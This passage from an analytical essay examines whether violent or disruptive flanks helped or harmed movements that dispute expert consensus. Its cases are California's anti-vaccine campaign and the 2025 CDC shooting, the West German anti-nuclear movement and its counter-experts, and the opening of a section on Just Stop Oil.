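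Some doctors then began writing medical exemptions for families who could no longer get nonmedical ones, and the share of kindergartners with a medical exemption rose from 0.2% to 0.7% in two years. Pan responded in 2019 with SB 276, which in its original form would have required the state health department to approve and track every medical exemption, according to KQED's *Anti-Vaccine Activist Assaults State Sen. Richard Pan, Posts Video to Facebook*. KFF Health News' *Vaccine Drama On Display In California's Capitol* describes a hearing that June at which doctors from the state's large medical providers supported the bill. Bob Sears, a doctor and national leader of the anti-vaccine movement, spoke at length for the opponents. The state medical board had put him on probation, but he was still one of the movement's few physicians.

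The opponents won their main concession before anyone used force. Governor Gavin Newsom said he was uneasy about officials making such a personal decision. In June Pan agreed to limit the reviews to doctors who wrote five or more exemptions a year and to schools with vaccination rates below 95%.

On 21 August Kenneth Austin Bennett, an activist who had once tried to run against Pan as a write-in candidate, followed the senator down a Sacramento street and shoved him from behind, broadcasting it live from his phone. Prosecutors charged Bennett with misdemeanour battery (CBS News, *Anti-Vaccine Activist Facing Battery Charge for Shoving State Senator*). Some activists suggested that Pan had staged the attack (Jezebel, *California State Senator and Sponsor of Pro-Vaccine Bills Was Assaulted*). Pan had already been receiving death threats and racist abuse for years. The day after the shove, he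 criticised Facebook in a Senate speech for leaving the video up, because he feared it would encourage others (The Business Journal, 2019). The legislature passed SB 276 about two weeks later, and Newsom signed it on 9 September.

Four days after that, on the last day of the session, a woman in the public gallery threw a menstrual cup of what appeared to be blood onto the Senate floor. The bill on exemptions was already law. Police arrested her on charges including assault and vandalism, according to SouthGATV's *California Senate floor is evacuated after a protester dumps apparent blood*. The senators moved to another room, and one visited a doctor the next morning (CalMatters, 2019).

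A lawful event that week also went badly for the movement. An anti-vaccine group, the Conscience Coalition, held a candlelight vigil for children it said vaccines had harmed or killed. According to a news report reproduced by History of Vaccines, the photographs on display included one of Ethan Lindenberger, who had chosen to get vaccinated against his parents' wishes and testified about it to Congress.

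The bill would very likely have passed without the shove, because Democrats held large majorities in both houses, medical providers supported it, and the governor had already obtained the change he wanted. Its passage soon afterwards therefore doesn't show that the shove backfired. No study seems to isolate the effect of the shove or the blood on opinion, and no poll seems to have been taken close enough to either to serve as a rough substitute.

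### Fifty-five minutes at Dodger Stadium

The protest at Dodger Stadium on 30 January 2021 was organised and disruptive but not violent. The stadium's car park was then one of the largest COVID-19 vaccination sites in the country. A group called Shop Mask Free Los Angeles had organised a rally nearby, according to Fox 5 DC's *'Scamdemic' anti-vaccine protest shuts down Dodger Stadium vaccine site* (2021), and some of the marchers went to the entrance. The fire department closed the gates from 1:50 to 2:45 p.m., so hundreds of drivers who had been queuing for hours had to wait longer. Police counted about 50 protesters and arrested none, according to Times of San Diego's *Dodger Stadium Protest*, and staff continued vaccinating everyone already inside.

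Fifty people protesting at Dodger Stadium's COVID-19 vaccination site delayed some injections by an hour and got national coverage, much of it hostile. California officials condemned the protest, and Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Anti-vaccine protesters temporarily shut down Dodger Stadium's COVID-19 vaccination site* quotes a statement that the "extremists tried to deny other people their choice to get the vaccine". This criticism was easy to make because the movement had spent years presenting itself as the defender of choice.

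The only polling from before and after this event is national. KFF, a health policy research organisation, asked Americans every month whether they would take a COVID-19 vaccine. The share who said they had already had a dose or wanted one as soon as possible rose from 47% in mid-January to 55% in mid-February. The share who would definitely refuse went from 13% to 15%, a change small enough to be sampling error. The increase in willingness almost certainly came from the vaccination programme itself, as people watched relatives get the injection without harm. An hour's delay in Los Angeles could hardly have shown up in a national poll, so these figures rule out only a very large effect in either direction.

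### The attack on the CDC

On 8 August 2025, Patrick Joseph White, 30, tried to enter the Atlanta headquarters of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, but guards stopped him. He drove to a pharmacy across the street and opened fire on CDC buildings (PBS News, 2025). He fired more than 180 shots, broke about 150 windows and killed police officer David Rose before shooting himself.

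Investigators found evidence of an anti-vaccine motive and of a personal crisis. The Georgia Bureau of Investigation (2025) recovered documents from White's home expressing discontent with the COVID-19 vaccine. Its director said White had written that he wanted to make the public aware of his discontent, according to PBS News. White blamed the vaccine for making him depressed and suicidal. He had no criminal record, but he had recently talked about suicide, and someone had contacted the police about it several weeks earlier. His father told police that White was upset about his dog's death and had become fixated on the vaccine, according to a law enforcement official cited by Michigan Public (2025).

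The bureau's updates up to 12 August 2025 named no accomplice or organisation. White held a belief that the movement promotes and chose a target it had long denounced, but nothing investigators had released by then shows that any group recruited or directed him. Counting him as a member of a radical flank, as Greenpeace's volunteers at Lyng were, would be misleading. Onlookers may still have blamed the movement for what he did, which is enough for a radical flank effect to occur.

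The CDC staff union said that misinformation was at least partly to blame for the shooting and had put employees at risk. On 20 August more than 750 current and former staff of the health department and its agencies signed a letter accusing Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, of endangering them by spreading false claims. Kennedy had condemned the shooting and visited the site. A week after the letter, the administration dismissed the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, who later testified that Kennedy had told her to approve vaccine recommendations in advance. There is little sign that the attack made it politically harder to change vaccine policy.

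KFF measured trust in the CDC for vaccine information before and after the attack. Among Democrats, it fell from about 70% in April 2025 to 64% in September and 55% in January 2026. The Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary* reports that Republican trust fell from 51% in April to 43% in January. There is no sign here of the increase in support that often follows an attack on an institution. But Kennedy was in charge of the agency by then, and many Democrats who felt for its staff would have had less faith in its advice, two feelings the polls cannot separate.

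### How the movement gained control

Robert F. Kennedy Jr. reached office through conventional politics rather than physical confrontation. He had chaired Children's Health Defense, one of the best-known anti-vaccine groups, and ran for president in the 2024 election. In August 2024 he suspended his campaign and endorsed Donald Trump, who nominated him as health secretary after winning. The Senate confirmed him in February 2025 by 52 votes to 48.

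In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), the panel of outside experts that advises the CDC on who should get which vaccine, saying they had financial ties to drug companies. His replacements included Robert Malone, a doctor who did early research on mRNA, and Retsef Levi, a professor of operations management at MIT. As panel members, Malone and Levi helped write the official view that they would have challenged as counter-experts at a legislative hearing. The new committee voted to weaken the recommendations for COVID-19 vaccines and for vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B. On 5 January 2026 the CDC went further and cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children.

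The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional body for children's doctors, had sued along with other medical groups. On 16 March Judge Brian Murphy suspended the January cuts, the committee's votes and 13 of its members. Federal law requires such panels to be balanced, but he ruled that Kennedy had picked people who were "distinctly unqualified", according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026). Murphy first asked whether the dissenters were qualified, whereas the Philippine judges in the Golden Rice case had treated qualified dissent as a reason for caution.

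The government appealed only against the suspension of the 13 members. At a hearing on 6 October 2026, the chief appeals judge said Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block them, so that part of the order may be overturned. No ruling had been reported by early December. Even if the government wins, the old childhood schedule stays in force for now. The committee has not met since December 2025. The CDC began looking for new members in late October, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* in The Defender, which is published by Children's Health Defense.

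The movement has also gone to court. In May 2025 a lawyer funded by Children's Health Defense sued the health department for failing to maintain a task force on safer childhood vaccines that a 1986 law required. The department restored the task force that August, shortly before its reply to the suit was due, but has not said that it did so because of the suit. A year later Trump gave the task force 90 days to propose changes, such as splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine into three injections. The task force missed the 8 November deadline, as The Defender's *HHS Misses Deadline for Task Force Report on Safer Childhood Vaccines* reports. Children's Health Defense has also filed a racketeering suit against the AAP, which is still pending.

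An alliance with a party has its own drawbacks. Kennedy gave the keynote speech at the group's conference in September 2026 and told hundreds of supporters that they had a friend in Trump's White House (PBS News' *RFK Jr. speaks at conference for anti-vaccine group he founded* (2026)). Some of his allies had doubts. Aaron Siri, a lawyer who has brought many of the movement's cases, complains in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit* that the justice department filed no evidence of the committee members' credentials and may not have been trying to win. In *ACIP Goes Back to Court*, Malone and Malone raise the possibility that the administration wanted no committee meeting before the November elections. They offer no proof, but a governing party, unlike an activist group, does have to worry about voters who like vaccines.

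### Exemptions, measles and trust

The share of kindergartners with an exemption from at least one vaccine, which the CDC reports annually, is the best measure of what parents do. It was 2.5% in 2019–20. From 2021–22 it rose by 0.3 or 0.4 points a year, to 3.6% in 2024–25, and then by 0.6 points to a record 4.2% in 2025–26. Axios' *Kindergarten vaccine exemptions rose in 2025-2026* (2026) reports increases in 41 states and the District of Columbia. In a year group of about 3.7 million, the latest rise means more than 20,000 additional children with exemptions. It came in the school year that began in the month of the CDC attack, so any revulsion the attack caused did not stop exemptions from growing faster.

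The share of newborns vaccinated against hepatitis B fell from 80% in 2022 to about 66% in 2026, according to a study in *NEJM Evidence* summarised in The Insider's *В США доля привитых от гепатита B младенцев упала до 66%* (2026). The decline began in 2023, before Kennedy's appointment, and sped up after it, so he seems to have accelerated an existing trend.

In November 2026 the United States lost the measles elimination status it had held since 2000. About 7,700 people had caught the disease since the start of 2025, and 13 had died (Steenhuysen, Roy and Mahatole, *US loses measles elimination status after nearly three decades*, 2026). The great majority of cases were in unvaccinated people. Kennedy, the movement's most powerful figure, blamed disruption to routine vaccination during the pandemic and pointed out that Canada, Britain and Spain had lost the same status. His point about the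 pandemic is fair, but he had spent years casting doubt on the vaccine. He also wrote that he continued to recommend MMR vaccination as the most effective way to prevent measles (Hindustan Times, *Health Secretary Kennedy vows to 'protect American families'*, 2026), the same advice given by the paediatricians who were suing him.

Control of the CDC did not bring the movement the trust that the CDC used to have. Three polls compare the early months of Kennedy's tenure with early 2026. The KFF figures appear above. CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines* reports the second poll, and OrthoAtlanta's *Trust In CDC Plummets Under Trump Administration, New Poll Shows* describes the third, from Harvard.

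| Poll | What people were asked about | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, April 2025 to January 2026 | CDC as a source of vaccine information | 70% → 55% | 51% → 43% |
| CIDRAP, June 2025 to March 2026 | Federal childhood vaccine recommendations | 81% → 66% | 69% → 63% |
| Harvard, 2025 to 2026 | CDC health recommendations | 92% → 34% | 63% → 67% |

The Harvard poll shows a far steeper fall in trust among Democrats than the other two polls do, which may be partly due to the wording of its questions. In all three polls, Democrats lost more trust than Republicans did. Only the Harvard poll found a gain among Republicans, and it was small. KFF had measured a larger gain earlier, when Republican trust in the CDC on vaccines rose by about ten points between 2023 and the first months of Trump's second term (KFF), but by January 2026 it was back to roughly its 2023 level. In March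 2020, about 85% of both Democrats and Republicans had trusted the agency.

Many people appear to have moved their trust to doctors outside government. In the poll CIDRAP reports, 35% had more confidence in the AAP's vaccine guidance than in the CDC's, and only 8% had more in the CDC's. Kennedy could replace the panel that spoke for the experts, but the experts still held the same view and could express it through another organisation.

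### Did militancy cost the movement anything?

One explanation for the movement's success is that radical acts did it little harm because its supporters already distrusted the experts. Someone who thinks the CDC is corrupt has no reason to change her mind about vaccines when a stranger shoves a senator. In the extreme case, people who believed the claim that Senator Pan staged the shove would not have held it against the movement at all.

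This explanation covers only people who were already supporters. In 2019, 84% of Americans told Gallup that it was extremely or very important for parents to have their children vaccinated. The movement needed to win over some of that majority, and those people were the most likely to be repelled by blood on the Senate floor. By 2024 the figure had fallen to 69%, so any backlash was too weak to prevent a 15-point shift in the movement's favour. But a backlash that reduced the shift by a point or two would be impossible to detect in a change of that size, so the evidence doesn't show whether there was a small backlash or none.

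The other explanation is that the gains came from political polarisation and would have happened without the radical acts. The Gallup figures support this much more directly. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents who called childhood vaccination extremely important fell from 52% to 26%, while the share on the Democratic side fell from 67% to 63%. A shove or a shooting might repel people or draw attention to a grievance, but it is hard to see why either effect would halve the figure in one party and barely change it in the other. The pandemic is a much more likely cause, because Republican and Democratic politicians took opposite sides on mandates for nearly two years.

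Kennedy's rise also depended on elections throughout. He would still have endorsed Trump and won Senate confirmation without the shove, the thrown blood, the hour-long disruption at Dodger Stadium or the attack on the CDC. He had replaced the vaccine committee two months before White opened fire. Without his alliance with Trump, he could not have appointed the new committee, which a judge later suspended.

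Polarisation is only part of the explanation. Exemptions rose in 41 states, which must include some that Democrats run, and hepatitis B vaccination began to fall while Joe Biden was president. Some of the change probably reflects a broader loss of confidence after the pandemic among supporters of both parties.

If militancy helped the movement, it most likely did so through intimidation, which polls would miss. Between April and December 2020, the Associated Press and Kaiser Health News counted 181 state and local public health leaders who had resigned, retired or lost their jobs, many of them after threats or political pressure over pandemic rules. Most of that anger concerned masks and closures, since hardly any vaccine was available yet. But threats can make a public health job unbearable without changing any parent's mind about vaccines, much as crop raids made field trials too expensive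 to run.

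## The West German campaign against nuclear power

The movements against GM crops and vaccines have relied on a handful of sympathetic scientists. The West German movement against nuclear power built its own research institutes, and some of their staff later advised the government. Other parts of the movement occupied building sites and fought the police, so the campaign is a good case for studying whether a violent flank harms a movement's experts.

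The dispute over nuclear power is only partly with expert consensus, since some of it concerns policy on which specialists disagree. But one of the campaign's first scientists, Dr Höpfner, told the Ecologic Institute that nuclear energy was so widely accepted at the time that "critical science hardly existed".

### Wyhl and Brokdorf

In early 1975 a few hundred people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, a village in wine-growing country near the French border. Police cleared the site, but several thousand people returned within days. The occupation was illegal and disruptive but largely peaceful. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, reports that it lasted most of the year, until the contractor, the state government and the protesters informally agreed on a moratorium on the plant, which was never built.

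At Brokdorf, on the Elbe north-west of Hamburg, the authorities issued the construction permit shortly after the federal election of autumn 1976, but announced it only once the company had brought in equipment overnight and police had sealed off the site. Two weeks later 10,000 people came to protest. Large groups broke through the police barriers, and the fighting that followed was the worst in the movement's history up to then, but the police held the site. A court halted construction in 1977, but work later resumed, and the plant ran from October 1986 until the end of 2021.

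The authorities at Brokdorf had learned from Wyhl and made sure that protesters never found an empty, unguarded site, so a peaceful occupation would have been much harder there. The slow growth of electricity demand also helped the opponents of Wyhl. In 1983 the state's premier said that the region would not need the plant for another decade. The two cases therefore do not show on their own that peaceful occupation works and violence fails.

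Brokdorf also had more influence on national politics. All the parties had kept nuclear power out of the 1976 election campaign, even after Wyhl. According to Kolb, the Brokdorf clashes put nuclear power at the top of the news, and state branches of the two governing parties, the Social Democrats (SPD) and the liberal Free Democrats (FDP), began to adopt anti-nuclear positions. The authorities issued no construction licences for nuclear plants between July 1977 and July 1982, and only three new projects went ahead after that.

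Kolb, who worked for a foundation that supports protest movements, credits this halt largely to disruptive protest between 1975 and 1977. Some of his evidence doesn't fit that claim well. He calls the tightening of the Atomic Energy Act the first blow to the industry, but it came in August 1976, before the clashes at Brokdorf. The clashes probably did speed up the split in the governing parties, which later made it harder to license plants. At Brokdorf itself, they delayed the plant.

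### What the courts accepted

The amended Act allowed a licence only if the operator had taken every precaution necessary given existing science and technology. The wording was so vague that judges had to decide what the science required, which let the movement's experts make their case in court. France had no atomic energy law, so its courts mostly considered whether officials had followed the right procedure. French opponents sued over more than fourteen planned plants between 1975 and 1981 and lost almost every time.

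The German opponents' first success came in a dispute over electricity supply. The licensing authority had ordered work at Wyhl to begin at once, despite a pending lawsuit, arguing that a delay would endanger the supply. In March 1975 the administrative court in Freiburg found this argument unconvincing and lifted the order.

Two years later the same court accepted a technical objection, ruling that the steel vessel around the reactor core might burst and that the plant needed a concrete shield to contain it. Within days a court in Würzburg ruled that such a shield was unnecessary at a different plant. A higher court overturned the Freiburg ruling in 1982, and the Federal Administrative Court upheld that decision in 1985, holding that the licensing authority, not the courts, should settle scientific disputes about risk. Judges could still check whether the authority had investigated the risk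 properly.

Opponents won their one lasting court victory at Mülheim-Kärlich on the Rhine. The builders had moved the reactor building to avoid a geological fault, and the authority had approved the change without properly reassessing the earthquake risk. The plant operated for about a year before the Federal Administrative Court revoked its permit in 1988, and it never restarted. By then, counter-experts were much more likely to win by finding something officials had overlooked than by persuading judges that the official science was wrong.

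Courts also suspended work at Brokdorf and three other sites in 1977. The Brokdorf court asked how it could identify a public interest in immediate construction when politicians contradicted one another about it. That part of the ruling was based on the politicians' disagreement and did not assess the counter-experts' calculations.

Even lawsuits that opponents lost could cost the industry a lot of money. Licensing officials tried to make permits "court-proof" by considering every conceivable safety objection, which made approvals take far longer. One 1981 study that Kolb cites estimated that German nuclear electricity cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, but would have cost 6.1 without the delays from court orders and changing safety requirements. That is a very large effect, and it rests on a single estimate. If the estimate is even roughly right, the campaign helped to raise the cost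 of nuclear power, so cost was not an entirely separate cause of the programme's decline.

### Scientists for the opposition

Opponents of the Wyhl plant needed scientists to testify in their lawsuit, so they approached student groups at the universities of Freiburg and Heidelberg. In Heidelberg, a tutorial of about 50 students and graduates checked the official estimates of how radioactive releases would reach people. According to ifeu, the institute that grew out of this group, the students and graduates found that the basis of those estimates was wrong in key areas. Their report led to clashes with the university, and in autumn 1977 seven of the young scientists and students founded ifeu to work independently.

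The Öko-Institut was founded on 5 November 1977. By its own count it had 27 founders, among them lawyers from the anti-nuclear movement, environmental activists, representatives of the Protestant church, and natural and social scientists. It set out to give the movement what the institute's *The 1960s and 1970s* calls independent scientific advice. The founders were plainly not neutral, and much of their early work consisted of counter-studies, in which they looked for mistakes in official reports.

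In their founding declaration, a year after Brokdorf, they also publicly distanced the movement's new scientific institute from the radicals and aligned it with citizens and the courts. They accused governments of smearing protest as a communist plot, and said that student circles attaching themselves to the ecological movement would not divert it from its democratic aims. They praised the courts as the only state institution that had helped citizens. The declaration is reprinted in *Made by Öko-Institut* (Roose 2002), a history that the institute commissioned.

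### Gorleben, 1979

The counter-experts faced their biggest test in Lower Saxony, where a company owned by the electricity utilities wanted to build a centre at Gorleben, near the East German border. The centre would store spent fuel, reprocess it to recover plutonium and uranium, and bury the waste in a salt dome. Ernst Albrecht, the state's Christian Democrat premier, favoured nuclear power but asked 20 foreign scientists known for criticising it to review the plan. The state paid them and gave them a secretariat, according to the Institute for Resource and Security Studies, one of whose researchers led the review's group on hazards.

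The reviewers then defended their report at a six-day hearing that began on 28 March 1979. According to *The Story of the Gorleben International Review*, five critical German scientists joined them, about 35 scientists took the project's side, and Albrecht attended throughout. The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker chaired the hearing, and no lawyers took part. Deutsches Atomforum, the nuclear industry's association, published the record as *Symposion der Niedersächsischen Landesregierung* (1979). Few movements that dispute official science have had their arguments examined this thoroughly or at government expense.

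On 16 May Albrecht announced his decision. He refused to license the design, but accepted only some of the technical objections.

| Issue | Albrecht's position |
|---|---|
| Pools of spent fuel that need constant cooling | Unacceptable. Safety must not depend on machinery or on people doing their jobs. |
| Highly radioactive waste kept as a liquid | Unacceptable in normal operation. |
| An attack in wartime | A real risk. The company must plan for underground storage. |
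| Theft of plutonium by staff | Harder to exclude than theft by outsiders. The federal government must decide whether to accept the risk. |
| Accidents inside the reprocessing plant | Controllable, with expensive precautions. |
| Radiation from normal operation | Far smaller than other everyday risks. |
| Burial in a suitable salt dome | No risk to people now or in the near future, and a small one later. |

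The two sides' estimates of the harm from radiation in normal operation differed less than their rhetoric suggested. About 25 in every 10,000 West Germans died of cancer each year. Albrecht said that the highest dose he would allow would raise this to 25.01 for people living nearby, and that the rate would be 25.06 by the critics' highest figures. In a population of a million, which would already have about 2,500 cancer deaths a year, that means one extra death by his figure or six by the critics'. The critics made a much stronger case on storage, where a single failure could release a vast amount of radioactivity.

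Albrecht concluded that the company could build a safe enough plant if it changed the design, so the critics won changes on specific points of engineering. He rejected the project anyway on political grounds, because there was no urgent need for reprocessing and much of the public was unconvinced. He also complained that he could not persuade people while leading members of the SPD and FDP opposed the plant.

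The hearing is hard to separate from other events that week. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, happened on the day the hearing opened, and about 100,000 people demonstrated peacefully in Hanover three days later. Tiggemann, in *The Elephant in the Room*, lists the hearing and the accident together as the background to Albrecht's decision.

Albrecht still wanted to explore the salt dome as a burial site, and the dispute over it lasted another four decades. A later Bundestag commission paper found serious flaws in how officials had picked Gorleben, including a lack of transparency and reasoned criteria. In 2020 the federal waste company dropped it from the search for a permanent repository on geological grounds. The critics had been right to doubt this dome, although salt may still be suitable elsewhere.

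In 1979 the Bundestag gave the critics a larger formal role by setting up an inquiry commission on future nuclear policy, made up of members of parliament and outside experts. Wolf Häfele, who had led the country's programme for fast breeders (reactors that produce more plutonium than they use), sat on it alongside Günter Altner, a co-founder of the Öko-Institut. In 1980 the commission presented parliament with four possible energy futures, two with nuclear power and two without. A majority recommended saving energy and putting off the final choice until about 1990.

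### Public opinion before and after Chernobyl

In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak compare opinion in eight countries. In the table, net opposition is the percentage who found the risks of nuclear power unacceptable minus the percentage who found it worthwhile. The last column compares nuclear power's share of electricity in 1988 with the share governments had planned in 1974.

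| Country | Net opposition, 1978 | Net opposition, 1987 | Planned share achieved by 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | +12 | +6 | 132% |
| France | +2 | −3 | 103% |
| Switzerland | −2 | +10 | 84% |
| **West Germany** | +11 | +19 | 72% |
| Britain | −32 | +1 | 44% |
| Netherlands | +26 | +27 | 11% |
| Italy | −24 | +46 | 0% |
| Denmark | −3 | +49 | 0% |

The Swiss figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990. The others come from the Eurobarometer.

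Opponents of nuclear power outnumbered supporters in West Germany by 11 points in 1978, after the worst of the Brokdorf clashes. The violence had not produced a pro-nuclear majority on this question, but without a comparable figure from before the clashes, it is impossible to tell whether it reduced support for the movement. Results differed on other questions, and in the polls Kolb uses, West Germans leaned slightly towards nuclear power. The eight-point rise by 1987 covers both Three Mile Island and the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, and these figures don't show how much of it to attribute to each.

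Chernobyl set off far more protest in West Germany than in France, the Netherlands or Switzerland. Fallout does not explain the difference well, because Austria and Finland received more of it than West Germany, and parts of France had very high readings. The West German movement was already campaigning against a reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, where 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month before the accident. Federalism also played a part. The government in Bonn said there was no acute danger, but state and local authorities closed playgrounds and banned fresh vegetables, and Bonn could not overrule them. The French government said much the same thing as Bonn but faced no such opposition from other authorities.

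Koopmans and Duyvendak argue that public opinion followed the movements' successes. In their account, people came to accept nuclear plants where governments built them anyway, and where governments gave up, people took this as proof that nuclear power was a bad idea. The table fits this argument, but the timing in Italy and Denmark does not, so opinion and the movements' successes probably influenced each other. Italy closed its plants after a referendum in November 1987, so Italian voters turned against nuclear power before the movement won. In Denmark, according to Kolb, the prime minister halted the nuclear plans in 1976 after seeing polls that showed strong opposition.

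### From moratorium to phase-out

Political scientists often explain the movement's results by how open the state was to challengers. The best-known statement of this view is Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), which compares four democracies. Kolb tested the view on 18 countries and found that openness made no significant difference overall, though it did matter in the 14 countries that had already committed themselves to nuclear power, including West Germany. Conflict among political leaders was the strongest predictor in both groups, while the strength of the movement alone predicted little. The Dutch movement drew far fewer protesters per head than the West German one but stopped a far larger share of its country's nuclear programme.

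Opponents of nuclear power in West Germany could influence policy in several ways. The states issued the licences, so a project could be stopped if one state government changed its mind. After Chernobyl, the SPD government of North Rhine-Westphalia refused to license the fast breeder at Kalkar, and the national party called for a phase-out within ten years. Cost mattered more at Wackersdorf, where the utilities abandoned the reprocessing plant in 1989, after years of protest and some severe clashes, when they found that reprocessing in France would be cheaper.

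The Greens made phasing out nuclear power a condition of joining a government. Activists from the anti-nuclear and other movements founded the party nationally in 1980, and it took enough votes from the SPD and FDP to worry both. Once in federal government with the SPD, it negotiated an agreement with the utilities in 2000 to limit the life of every reactor, and the agreement became law in 2002. In 2010, Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years.

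The Fukushima disaster in Japan reversed that within months. In March 2011 the government took eight reactors off the grid, and that summer parliament voted to close the rest by the end of 2022. New technical findings about German plants do not explain this decision, since the government's Reactor Safety Commission had reported in May that they were better protected against flooding and power failure than Fukushima had been. An ethics commission that Merkel appointed still recommended phasing out nuclear power within a decade. The last three plants closed on 15 April 2023, a few months late because Russia had cut off gas supplies.

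Fukushima alone cannot explain the phase-out either. In GlobeScan polls for the BBC, opposition to new reactors rose by 17 points between 2005 and 2011 in both Germany (from 73% to 90%) and France (from 66% to 83%), but France kept its reactors. Germany had a Green party taking votes from its rivals, a phase-out law the government had weakened only months earlier, and decades of work on how to do without nuclear power. The protests of the 1970s contributed to all of these, though by 2011 they were a distant cause.

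### Did violence discredit the counter-experts?

No survey seems to have measured trust in the movement's scientists before and after the clashes. The next best evidence is how officials treated them, which improved quickly. Less than three years after the first battle at Brokdorf, a conservative premier paid critics to review a nuclear project and listened to them for six days. If violence reduced the scientists' credibility with officials, other factors more than offset the loss.

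The scientists' work kept them some distance from the fighting. They wrote reports for judges and hearings, where opponents could check the calculations regardless of who had thrown stones. (Doctors who support the anti-vaccine movement have usually lent it their credentials, which are harder to check.) Most of the reviewers at Gorleben were also foreigners with no connection to the clashes. The Heidelberg scientists did suffer professionally, but for their report on Wyhl, not for anything that happened at Brokdorf.

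They were also willing to criticise activists. According to the Öko-Institut's *The 1990s*, its head of reactor safety, Michael Sailer, publicly called blockades of trains carrying nuclear waste in CASTOR containers counter-productive from late 1996. Roose devotes a chapter section to the episode and calls it an "incident" in the title, using the nuclear industry's word for a malfunction. Sailer later chaired the Reactor Safety Commission, the government's main advisory body on reactor safety. His appointment was partly political, since a Green minister oversaw it, but it meant that the commission's head came from an anti-nuclear institute.

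Having critical scientists was not enough to protect the French anti-nuclear movement's credibility. These scientists had organised by 1975, two years before the Öko-Institut was founded. In July 1977, at least 40,000 people demonstrated at Malville, the site of a fast breeder reactor, and the protest turned into a violent clash with police. Kolb says that the French movement lost much of its credibility and never fully recovered, whereas the German movement kept its mass following after Brokdorf. He argues that disruption changed policy in Germany but not in France because German politicians were more divided over nuclear power and the Greens threatened to take votes from the governing parties. No French court would weigh the counter-experts' safety arguments, and no large party was ready to adopt them. After Malville, the public had less reason to distinguish the movement from the people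 who fought the police.

### Deaths, emissions and second thoughts

The most serious objection to the German campaign is that it helped to close one of the safest and cleanest sources of electricity. The research site Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and gas about 3. The figure for nuclear power is about 0.03, including the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. According to median figures the IPCC published in 2014, coal power emits about 820 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour over its life cycle, and nuclear power about 12.

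Brokdorf could generate about 11 terawatt-hours a year. On these averages, producing that much electricity from coal would cause about 270 deaths and emit 9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, while the nuclear plant would cause less than one death and emit about 0.13 million tonnes. Modern German coal plants are cleaner than the European average behind the death rate, so 270 is probably too high, but even a much lower figure would exceed the nuclear plant's. Germany built a great deal of wind and solar power as it closed its reactors, and could have used that power to close coal plants sooner instead.

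This evidence counts heavily against the claim that nuclear power was too dangerous to use when the alternative was coal. The counter-experts' own plans were weak on this point. A 1980 Öko-Institut study of how West Germany could prosper without oil and uranium relied on coal for much of the energy. The figures are less relevant to other objections, such as the cost of new plants, the storage of waste or the theft of plutonium. Defenders of the movement can also argue that reactors were safe partly because critics had forced regulators to tighten safety requirements, although nobody knows how many accidents this prevented.

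Many Germans now have doubts about the phase-out. In a March 2025 Innofact poll, 55% favoured a return to nuclear power (Shelton, *German poll*, 2025), while 36% were against it and 9% were undecided (Statista, *Befürworten Sie den Wiedereinstieg von Deutschland in die Atomkraft?*, 2025). Responses depend heavily on the wording, however. When a 2024 survey for the German Federal Environmental Foundation asked which energy sources the country should use more in future, only 29% chose nuclear power (DBU, 2024).

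The government has not changed course. Koller and Cezanne (2026) summarise a motion, debated that March, in which the far-right AfD quoted the president of the European Commission calling the decline of nuclear power in Europe a strategic mistake. In May the AfD told a parliamentary committee that it had asked the chancellor why the government would not reconsider, given that operators and industry associations thought a restart possible (Bundestag, 2026). The party acknowledged that the industry was divided on the question.

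## Just Stop Oil and the evidence on climate protest

Climate campaigners can cite almost all climate scientists, whereas West German opponents of nuclear power had to build up their own body of experts. Since 2022 the best-known radical flank of the British climate movement has been Just Stop Oil, whose supporters have blocked motorways, thrown soup at a painting and halted a snooker match. Researchers surveyed the public just before and after one of its campaigns, and others have run experiments on similar protests, so the evidence on public opinion is much better than it is for crop raids or protests at reactor sites.

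### From oil depots to Stonehenge

Just Stop Oil formed in February 2022 to make the British government end new fossil fuel licensing and production. Its supporters said climate science required this. In January 2025 two of them chalked "1.5 is dead" on Charles Darwin's tombstone in Westminster Abbey, after 2024 became the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times. One said that Darwin "would be following the science" and would be as upset as they were with the government for ignoring it. The slogan slightly overstated the science, because the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C goal refers to warming averaged over decades.

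The group demanded a policy, but it takes few steps to get from the science to that demand. In 2021 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, published a route to net zero emissions by 2050 that needed no new oil and gas fields beyond those already approved. Novara Media's *Burnham Approves New North Sea Gas Drilling in ‘Act of Climate Vandalism’* (2026) quotes Miatta Fahnbulleh, now the energy secretary, who wrote in 2022 that to have a chance of staying within 1.5°C "we can't have any new oil or gas fields". None of this settles whether Britain should leave its fields undeveloped while other countries keep theirs running.

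Just Stop Oil's first big campaign directly targeted oil. In April 2022 supporters blockaded ten oil facilities, and about 35 of them sabotaged petrol pumps at two motorway service stations. Later targets were more varied. On 14 October Phoebe Plummer and Anna Holland threw tomato soup over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, which was behind glass, causing about £10,000 of damage to the frame. London police made 677 arrests during 32 days of disruption that autumn. From 7 to 11 November supporters climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and police closed several stretches. In later years supporters interrupted the World Snooker Championship and Wimbledon, and sprayed Stonehenge with orange cornflour.

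Nearly all of this was disruptive and much of it was illegal, but the group didn't set out to injure anyone. Blocking roads can still endanger people. In November 2023 police said that protesters on Waterloo Bridge had held up an ambulance with its blue lights on, but the group said the police had caused the blockage.

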